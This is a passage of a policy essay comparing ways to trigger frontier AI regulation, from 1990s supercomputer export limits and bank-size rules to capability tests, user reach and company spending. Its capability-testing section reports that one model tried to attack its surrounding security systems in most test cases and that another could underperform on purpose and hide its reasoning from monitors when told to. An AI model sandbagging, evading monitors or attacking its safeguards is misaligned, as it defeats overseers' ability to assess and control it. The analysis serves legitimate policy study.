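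*Building on the Basics* (1995) became much of the basis for the limits Clinton announced that October, according to Georgia Tech's publication record. It recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year and suggested that most military uses were already possible, or soon would be, on computers whose export nobody could control. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the well-known example of the F-22 fighter, whose designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

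Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". High-performance computers had many military uses, but it was hard to find one that was extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and impossible without a computer that governments could control.

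### How clusters defeated the limit

The limit applied to individual machines, but a buyer could purchase ordinary computers, connect them with a fast network, and use software to run parts of a calculation on them at the same time. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit for Congress, reported that people had built such clusters from readily available parts, with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit for tier 3 countries was then 28,000. One of the clusters pictured in the audit was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

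Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security", the same phrase Governor Newsom later used about SB 1047. But clusters were imperfect substitutes for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The controls could still slow a foreign laboratory down and make its work harder, even if they couldn't keep it from getting the computing power.

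MTOPS was also a poor way to rank individual machines. It depended mainly on processor speed and left out how quickly data moved between the processor, the memory and other machines. Experts meeting in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

### Congress asks for notice and reasons

Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was military. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in 1997 several high-performance computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence.

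Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The exporter needed a licence if a department such as Defense or Energy objected within ten days. Officials also had to check on the computers after delivery. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only after reporting to Congress and waiting six months, later shortened to 60 days. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply similar computers, every potential military use of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security.

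The reports dealt mostly with availability. GAO found that the August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of 172 known military uses that ran on computers up to the new limit. Industry expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so the administration set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. In the terms of the 1995 study, officials were setting the limit by the lower bound and paying little attention to the upper one.

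They also relied on forecasts that could be wrong. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 followed a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be common. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the justification for the increase, and IT World Canada reported that only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a machine.

Frequent changes to the limits created extra work. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised them again that October to reflect advances in technology. In the 2001 fiscal year, the Bureau approved 32 licences, refused one and returned 39 applications, most often because the exporter had not needed a licence. By January 2002, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the backlog of inspections had reached about 700 and included computers that were no longer advanced enough to control.

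The 1997 law also made it hard to abandon the controls. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending them because no meaningful measure was available, but the law required him to keep them. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

### The measure changes in 2006

The replacement came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate controls on arms and related technology. They agreed on a new formula in December 2005, and Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted it in American rules the following April:

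adjusted peak performance = sum over processors of (peak speed × weight)

The formula counts only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, because counting operations on shorter numbers had overstated the usefulness of cheap processors for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It multiplies operations per second by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion unweighted operations per second and an ordinary one above 2.5 trillion.

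The government had considered counting processors or including the speed of memory and connections, but found that these alternatives were hard to define or required more confidential information from manufacturers. It chose a limit that took account of what Chinese clusters could already do and focused on specialised machines, so it stopped trying to control the computing power that clusters had made widely available.

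GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) concluded that the president's report had not fully covered the three subjects Congress required.

Clustering would not defeat a training threshold in the same way, because spreading a run across thousands of ordinary chips does not reduce its total compute. Better algorithms are a closer parallel, because they can let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute and so stay below the threshold.

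An AI disclosure law also doesn't depend on keeping a technology scarce, which matters much more for export controls and training caps. A developer's test results can be useful even if anyone can download a similar model.

### Bank size and supervision by judgement

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted stricter supervision of banks whose failure could harm the whole economy. That harm is hard to measure in advance, so the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 used size as a proxy. Bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in total assets faced stress tests and stricter capital and liquidity rules, and had to plan for their own orderly failure.

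Many regional banks argued that the threshold treated them too much like the largest Wall Street banks. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion if their risks justified it. The Federal Reserve's 2019 rules combined size with other measures, such as reliance on short-term funding, and reduced the requirements for many mid-sized banks.

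Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The government judged the danger to other banks serious enough to protect all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. In its own review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also found that the lighter rules and a less assertive approach had made the bank harder to supervise effectively. Stricter rules might not have saved it. But the failure of a bank well below $250 billion had mattered to the whole system, and regulators' power to treat such banks more strictly had not been enough to prevent it.

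A bank's assets are a better measure of how much damage its failure could do than of how likely it is to fail. Training compute has a similar limitation because it doesn't account for a model's safeguards. But a compute threshold becomes outdated much faster than an asset threshold. Congress raised the asset threshold for banks fivefold after eight years, while the largest training runs have grown about fivefold in a single year.

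For insurers and other financial companies that are not banks, Dodd-Frank relied on case-by-case judgement. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators, could place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision. In 2012 the council adopted a numerical filter, under which it would look more closely at a company that had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. This filter closely resembles Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as an initial filter.

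The Council designated four companies under this power. One, the insurer MetLife, sued. In 2016 a federal court cancelled its designation because the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress and had ignored the cost of designation. The Council released the other three by the end of 2018. The European Commission may face similar challenges if it designates AI models below 10^25 operations, so it will need good evidence about each model.

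### Two European platform thresholds

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 reserves its heaviest duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks and undergo independent audits. User numbers are a proxy for how widely a service could spread illegal or harmful content.

Forty-five million is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust the figure if the population changes by at least 5%. This relative threshold works well because population figures are public, change slowly and don't depend on what any platform does. A threshold tied to the largest training run has none of those advantages.

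Counting users has been more difficult. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other companies, and only the part of its business that hosts other sellers counts as a platform. Zalando estimated that about 30 million of its users should count. The Commission used the full 83 million because Zalando could not separate users who had seen other sellers' products from those who had not. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's approach in September 2025. AI developers could have similar disputes over how to count the compute for synthetic data or merged models.

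The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, is the closest precedent for the AI Act's presumption. It regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes two sets of tests:

- It has had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
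- That service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

A company can argue that it is "exceptionally" not a gatekeeper, but the Commission may reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The EU's rules and guidance for AI models also use both words.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption in 2023. It argued that most of its market value came from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to established companies such as Meta. The Commission designated it anyway, and the General Court upheld the decision in July 2024. The court considered ByteDance's global value relevant because it showed the company's financial strength, and found that TikTok was too large and established by then to count as a challenger. ByteDance appealed the ruling.

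Other rebuttals succeeded. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although they met the thresholds. It later designated Apple's iPadOS, which did not meet all of them. A presumption can therefore work if the regulator is willing to make exceptions in both directions.

AI developers have a harder task than ByteDance did. A platform company has two months to notify the Commission, while an AI developer has two weeks under the AI Act. The Commission then normally has 45 working days to decide on a platform's designation, and most duties start six months after designation. Platforms can also point to years of user data, which the developer of an unfinished model doesn't have.

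The Commission can refine how companies count users under the Digital Markets Act, but only the legislature can change the main thresholds. This restriction is less of a problem for user numbers than it would be for compute, because Europe's population limits how many users a company can have there.

### Screening polluted land

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a cheap calculation to decide whether a polluted site needs a full study of the risks to wildlife. Under its 1997 guidance for the Superfund clean-up programme, assessors calculate a hazard quotient for each contaminant:

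hazard quotient = estimated exposure ÷ exposure thought to be safe

They make cautious assumptions, normally using the highest concentration found at the site and assuming that animals spend all their time there. A quotient below 1 suggests that the contaminant poses little risk. A higher one leads to further study, and the agency doesn't set clean-up levels from this first calculation.

Suppose the soil contains 12 milligrams of a metal per kilogram and the safe level is 4. Dividing the first by the second gives a quotient of 3, so the assessors investigate further. If they find that the animals feed at the site only a fifth of the time, the exposure falls to a fifth and the quotient to 0.6.

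Scientists can revise the safe level for each substance when new toxicity tests appear, without changing the formula or passing a law. The method works poorly for untested substances. It also can't measure how much danger a site poses, since a quotient of 30 doesn't mean ten times the harm of a quotient of 3.

This screen serves the same purpose as an initial filter based on compute, but it rests on better evidence. The safe level comes from experiments on the substance's effects, whereas the figures of 10^25 and 10^26 did not come from any comparable test of danger. The screen's cautious assumptions also make it more likely to flag a harmless site than to miss a dangerous one. To get the same protection from a compute threshold, legislators would have to set it well below the compute of models known to be dangerous, and developers would then have to evaluate many more harmless models.

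### Revising the number and the measure

Officials knew early that supercomputer limits would become outdated. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed limits obsolete and proposed an index. Ten years later, the Commerce Department promised in *High Performance Computers* to review the limits every six months while it looked for a better measure. Reviews alone were therefore not enough. In each one, officials mainly examined what the computer industry was about to sell, which is easier to find out than what a foreign military could do with those computers.

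AI regulators could fall into the same habit, because counting the models above a threshold is easier than finding out which ones are dangerous. A useful review would also record the least compute any developer has used to produce each dangerous ability. That record would serve as something like the upper bound in the 1995 study and show when a threshold had become too high to cover models with those abilities.

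The measure may also need to change, as Bommasani and colleagues warn, and changing it can be slow. The 1997 law named the MTOPS measure, which was replaced more than five years after GAO found it was no longer valid. The AI Act handles this better than California's SB 53, because the Commission can add benchmarks without a new law.

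## Capability tests as a trigger

A capability trigger imposes a duty when tests show that a model has a specified ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers without human help. Unlike a compute threshold, it can cover a small model with a dangerous skill and leave out a large model without that skill. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies with capability triggers, but no regulator had adopted one.

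### Compute, capability and risk

A government worried about cybercrime could use three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold would cover every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a capability threshold would cover every model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in secure software. A risk threshold would limit the harm itself, for example by forbidding a release that raised the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues would use each threshold for a different purpose.

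| Threshold | What it measures | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Very imperfect proxy for risk | First filter, leading to scrutiny and some precautions |
| Capability | What the model can do | Leaves out attackers' intentions and society's defences | Main trigger for further safeguards, including a pause |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Estimates are still unreliable | Help set the capability thresholds |

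Other industries use risk thresholds directly. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Because risk estimates for AI are less reliable, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mostly to help set capability triggers. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then map how an ability could lead to harm, and then set the trigger at the level of ability where the risk becomes too high. They found that companies tended to ask whether an ability could cause a disaster without asking how likely that was, which can make a trigger too strict. Without a common measure of risk, a company may also unknowingly set its triggers for hacking and persuasion at very different levels of danger.

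### The steps, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Using a capability trigger takes five steps:

1. Name the dangerous ability and the level that matters.
2. Choose tests for it.
3. Draw out the model's best performance, by giving it suitable tools and enough time and by removing refusals that would hide what it can do.
4. Compare the results with the level.
5. Apply the duty.

OpenAI went through these steps in August and September 2026 with its model GPT-6 Astra. Under the company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

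In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working code that exploits them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a protected browser to run commands on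 the computer, and gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

The results came in over several weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

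OpenAI released Astra two days later despite the rating, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company judged that its new safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities at first. In November, OpenAI also rated a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and offered it only to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

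In August, OpenAI took precautions because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold. Legislators could learn most from this example. If a duty begins only once someone proves that a model is dangerous, a developer can delay it by testing badly. Requiring the developer to rule out the danger instead gives it a reason to test well.

Anthropic, by contrast, appears to have relied on its judgement of the underlying risk when its Opus 4.7 model met the literal wording of the company's threshold for significant help with chemical or biological weapons.

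Part of the difference may come from how easily each ability can be tested. A tester can check whether an exploit works by running it. Whether a model gives "significant" help with a biological weapon depends on what people could have done without the model, and measuring that takes something like the long trial by Hong and colleagues, which was still inconclusive. A capability trigger would therefore be much easier to write into law for hacking than for biological weapons.

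### Two studies for the European Commission

The AI Act's main test compares a model's general capabilities with those of the most advanced models, rather than looking for any one dangerous ability. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six external studies to help apply the Act, including the one by Erben and colleagues on compute and two on tests.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining several benchmarks into one score. They ran four benchmarks on 33 models and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. To get a model's score, the team writes each benchmark result as a number from 0 to 1, multiplies it by that benchmark's weight, adds up the products and subtracts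 5.25. For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation looks like this:

| Benchmark | Weight | Llama 3.1 405B's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.732 | 1.90 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.359 | 1.17 |
| MATH Level 5 | 2.30 | 0.452 | 1.04 |
| HumanEval, a coding test | 1.98 | 0.829 | 1.64 |

The products add up to about 5.75, so the model scores about 0.5. The regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example reference model, which gives a threshold of 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reach it, including GPT-4o.

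Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below the threshold, although Meta trained it with nearly four times the 10^25 operations that create the legal presumption. A developer in Meta's position could use a test like this as good evidence to rebut the presumption.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would start with the cheapest tests to save money. A model that scored below, say, 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. Only models that also did well on science and mathematics would go on to longer tests, in which they work as agents on software and machine-learning tasks. As a rough guide, no benchmark should cost more than $1,000 to run or take one skilled person more than three days.

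Removing any one benchmark changed the ranking of models only slightly, with similarity scores between 0.91 and 0.93 on a scale where 1 means an identical order. But the team calls the exercise a proof of concept, and the data contain obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on the hard mathematics test, far above GPT-4o's 48%. The 73% may be a statistical estimate that the team used to fill in a missing score.

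General ability is also different from a tendency to cause harm. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a second trigger for models that do badly on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model gives dangerous help or behaves harmfully. A more capable model can be less prone to harmful behavior. In tests where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases, while the more capable Astra never did.

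Safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover only one narrow behaviour. Tests for hacking are fairly mature, but tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. On the AI Luminate benchmark, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models fail more than 10% of the time.

Vanschoren also wants to limit the most expensive tests to models that pass a minimum level of general ability or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This keeps costs down but partly undermines the case for a second trigger. Vanschoren warns that a model behind the frontier might still help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. But the first round would test only for general ability, manipulation and loss of control, so the developer of such a model might never have to run the tests that would reveal the danger.

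### Results that come late or mislead

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once a model exists. People at OpenAI were already working with Astra when the company realised the model might be Critical. If someone had stolen it a week earlier, the stricter security would have come too late.

Testing at fixed stages reduces this problem. A developer could test partly trained versions each time the compute doubles, then test again before its own staff use the model and before release. OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models must pass a test of whether they respect their instructions and limits before staff can use them, and then go through a period of restricted use. Abilities can still appear between tests, so a forecast or the amount of compute has to trigger protection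 against theft.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose retiring a benchmark when the three best models come within a percentage point of the maximum, and reviewing the whole set every six months. They thought HumanEval, one of the benchmarks in their set, might already have reached that point in May 2025. A perfect score can still show that a model has crossed a threshold, but not by how much. A legislature that named a particular benchmark in a statute would repeat the mistake Congress made with the MTOPS measure for computer exports.

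**Weak testing makes a model look safer than it is.** A model may fail a capability test only because the testers used the wrong tools or, as with DeepSeek-R1, allowed too few tokens. A developer might also weaken the test on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator prescribe the procedure in detail and forbid training on the test questions. If the regulator got a much better result using the developer's stated method, the regulator's result would count.

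They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would see them. That makes sense for tests of mathematics and coding, but hardly for tests of biological weapons capability, because a high score there would attract few customers.

A harder problem is that the model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. In most of these tests, OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so the results show that Astra can deceive testers but not that it does so unprompted. Still, a regulator can't rely entirely on test scores if a model can lower them undetected. Training compute is a useful check because the model can't change it. If a model from a very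 large training run scores surprisingly badly, the regulator should ask for more tests.

### Who does the grading

OpenAI wrote the threshold that it applied to Astra, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. A group of its own leaders recommends the safeguards. The company can also change the rules, whereas a law could hardly let a company rewrite its own obligations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. The new version may well be stricter, since the monitoring OpenAI was introducing adds about 20% to the computing it needs.

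OpenAI's rating of Astra delayed parts of the model's development and release, which went against the company's commercial interests. This one decision is some evidence that a company can rate its own models honestly, but a company with less money or a stronger competitor might decide differently.

The usual answer is to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI said that it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Evaluators chosen by the developer may hesitate to criticise it if they want to be invited back, so it would be better for a law to let the regulator choose them. Another reason to involve the government, as Koessler and colleagues point out, is that it holds the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points, while companies know most about what their models can do.

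### Compute first, then tests

In a two-stage design, training compute determines which developers have to test their models, and the test results determine what safeguards those models need. Koessler and colleagues recommend this design, which follows from the principle that a crude measure should trigger only mild duties.

Larch, the imaginary Canadian developer, forecasts that its training run will use 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold. Under this approach, it would have to secure its systems and agree on a testing schedule with the regulator before training. Larch would test the model at several points, and an independent evaluator would repeat the most important tests on the finished version. If the model was well behind the leading models and had no dangerous abilities, Larch could drop the extra precautions. If it could hack as well as Astra, Larch would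 have to restrict access to it, even though its training compute was only 20% above the threshold.

A compute threshold would still miss models trained with less compute, though a cheap test could catch some of them. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most developers already run MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, so a law could require any developer to notify the regulator when a model scores above a set level, whatever its training compute. This requirement would cover efficient general-purpose models but not specialised biological tools, which don't answer general-knowledge questions.

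The EU AI Act comes closest to this design, because its compute presumption leads to a duty to test. But developers often have to contest the presumption before they have a finished model, and a good test result doesn't automatically end their duties. The Commission could bring the Act closer to the two-stage design by adding a benchmark through a delegated act and by giving developers a clear way to end their duties after testing.

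California's SB 53 also applies a compute threshold first, but only large developers have to assess their models' capabilities, and they set the capability thresholds themselves. South Korea adds conditions on a system's technology and risks to its compute threshold, but sets no test score for either.

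## Reach, revenue and company size as triggers

A trigger can also depend on a model's reach, meaning the number of people or businesses that use it, or on the revenue or research spending of the company behind it. Reach is a feature of the model, while revenue and research spending are features of the company, and a trigger that depends on them is called entity-based. Reach and revenue can change separately. If a start-up licenses its model to a messaging app with 40 million users, the model's reach jumps, even if the start-up earns very little. If an oil company then buys the start-up, the start-up becomes part of a group with enormous revenue, but the model's reach stays the same.

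### Risks that grow with use

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure reach under the AI Act. It belongs to the same Joint Research Centre series as the studies on compute and capability tests.

Röttger and colleagues concentrate on harms that arise only when many people use a model. A chatbot that leans slightly against regulating AI may rarely change a user's mind in a single conversation, but over millions of conversations it could shift public opinion. The same applies to gender stereotypes, a bias towards American customs, and wrong answers about climate change. These harms don't require an advanced model or malicious users. They think these harms are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certainly happening already.

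It is less clear that putting such a model in the systemic-risk class would help. The draft Code of Practice that Röttger and colleagues examined singled out four risks that all come from advanced capabilities. Protecting a model's parameters against theft does not reduce political bias, although a developer could add tests for bias to its risk assessment. The Act also ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which fits poorly with a bias that any chatbot can have.

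### Counting users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. The definition excludes people who only read an article that the chatbot wrote, because otherwise almost every internet user would count towards the reach of every major model.

Each month, companies would report three counts for each model they offer: registered users of their websites and apps, internet addresses of unregistered visitors, and customers who connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API). Only users who send more than a minimum number of requests would count. The API count alone would greatly understate the number of users, since one customer may run an app with millions of them. App operators would therefore have to report their users too.

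Suppose a developer has 2 million registered users on its website and 3,000 API customers, one of which runs an app with 6 million users. The developer's own figures add up to 2,003,000, and adding the users reported by the app brings the total to 8,003,000. Anyone who uses both the website and the app counts twice. Röttger and colleagues expect this double counting to make little difference, but it could matter more for a model built into several products that the same people use every day.

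Only companies above a reporting threshold, probably in the thousands of users, would have to send these figures, and Röttger and colleagues expect hundreds of companies to pass it. Reach itself would become a reason for concern at a higher threshold, in the millions of users. Because little public information exists on how many people in the EU use each model, they suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing either number. They leave open whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand these reports, which is an important question because many of the reporting companies would only be running someone else's model.

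### The presumption at 10,000 businesses

The AI Act already includes a numerical threshold for reach. Under Annex XIII, as the study quotes it, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion with no numerical threshold.

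This presumption is weaker than the one at 10^25 operations. It settles only one of the criteria the Commission considers, and the model is classified as posing systemic risk only if the Commission then designates it.

Counting businesses can also give a very different result from counting people. A model offered to 10,000 small accounting firms meets the presumption even if only 30,000 people use it, while a model available only through one messaging app with 40 million users does not, because it has a single business user. The Digital Markets Act avoids this problem by requiring large numbers of both businesses and individual users.

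### What a user count misses

Even a highly capable model has almost no reach if nobody outside the company can use it. If the company plans to release the model, it still can't measure reach in advance. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers can determine a model's impact only after deployment. That may be soon enough to address a gradual shift in public opinion, but it is too late to protect the model from theft during training. A dangerous model may also have few users because its developer restricts access. For example, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, only to vetted customers.

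Downloaded models pose another difficulty because the developer can't see who is running them. Röttger and colleagues would get usage figures from companies that host such models for others, and would ignore people who run a model on their own computers, whom they expect to add little to the total. They reject download counts as a substitute because one download may serve one person or a million, and the count doesn't show when people stop using the model.

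Röttger and colleagues also think reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, are more worried about wide use. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one AI system, an attacker who manipulates it could make products across the economy fail at once, even if the model has no dangerous abilities. A user count would be a good measure of that risk.

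### The case for regulating companies

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office.

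Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the premise that training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, beat many leading models at coding but was probably trained with well under 10^26 operations. They also expect disputes over what to count, such as whether a small model should be covered if its developer trained it using a better architecture discovered by a model above the threshold. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the laws now in force, because Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean the work done before reinforcement learning, while California and the EU count reinforcement learning as well. But neither counts the computation a model uses to answer questions.

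The next premise is that some serious risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that a company relies on for safety. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a skilled agent lacks dangerous biological data and a weak model has it. These risks are a convincing reason for duties that cover the whole company, but they don't justify using the company's size to decide who has those duties, because a law could impose them on anyone who has trained one model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that such a law would bring many of the same benefits.

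They also argue that companies are easier for legislators to track because they change more slowly than models. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. With a company trigger, the regulator can ask each firm to disclose regularly what abilities and dangers it has found in any of its models, so nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. But spending also raises questions of definition. For example, the sample text has no rule for dividing the cost of a data centre that a company uses for both research and customers.

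Ball and Ramakrishnan's remaining premise is that while the risks are so uncertain, regulation's main task is to help the public and government understand them. If finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A spending trigger avoids this, since a company's research budget doesn't depend on its test results.

### Small developers, subsidiaries and sales

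The most serious objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size for this reason, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with an influential model. A threshold based on the number of employees could miss even OpenAI or Anthropic, while covering a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude that huge company, but could still miss a small developer of a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, but they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse of such models.

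A large developer might also divide its research among several companies so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that existing law can deal with this, for example through banking rules based on who controls a company. They also expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

A model can also stay in wide use after its developer's spending falls. Under the sample trigger, a laboratory that spent $1.5 billion in 2026 and $800 million in 2027 would be exempt in 2028 unless it planned to spend more than $1 billion again, even if millions of people still used its models. If it sold a model to a company with a small research budget, the buyer would have no duties either. A compute threshold doesn't necessarily solve this problem. California's duties apply to whoever trained the model, so a buyer that only ran it might have none.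 The EU's duties apply to the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, so they are more likely to pass to the buyer.

### Revenue or research spending?

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) prefer thresholds based on revenue to those based on research costs or compute. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and start-ups it funds would benefit from an exemption for companies with low revenue.

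They argue that it is often unclear whose costs to count. If one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another company $40 million to train, the total could be $10 million or $50 million. They estimate that the final training run for one of DeepSeek's small models, which builds on Meta's Llama, cost less than $1,000, but that all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. Revenue is easier to attribute, and a company with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors.

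Revenue is a good measure of who can pay, but it doesn't reliably identify who is building something dangerous, because a laboratory can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a model before it sells anything. The level of the threshold also matters. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion, far above the revenue of any specialised AI laboratory when they wrote.

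### Four types of threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds into four types. It treats training compute as a measure of cost.

| Type | Example | When the developer can know the result | Assessment by Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Generally undesirable |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Best used as an initial filter, and not alone |
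| Model | Score on a hacking test | After training | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Promising, but developers of open models may lack the data |

Bommasani and colleagues would choose the type of trigger to suit the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups could exempt small businesses, while one worried about misuse could base the trigger on test results. They also ask whether outsiders can check the figure a trigger relies on. Citing earlier AI policy in New York, they warn that a law may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

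California's legislature nevertheless put a general revenue test in SB 53 a few months later. The report's warning about large companies in other industries matters less for this law, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

### Anthropic's combination

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly as advice to the US federal government. It would cover developers that meet both of these conditions:

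- They develop models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- Their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million, or their yearly spending on AI research and development exceeds $1 billion.

A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a training run of 10^25 operations, so the compute condition would probably exempt few such companies. It would mainly exempt companies that earn a lot from AI products but don't train large models.

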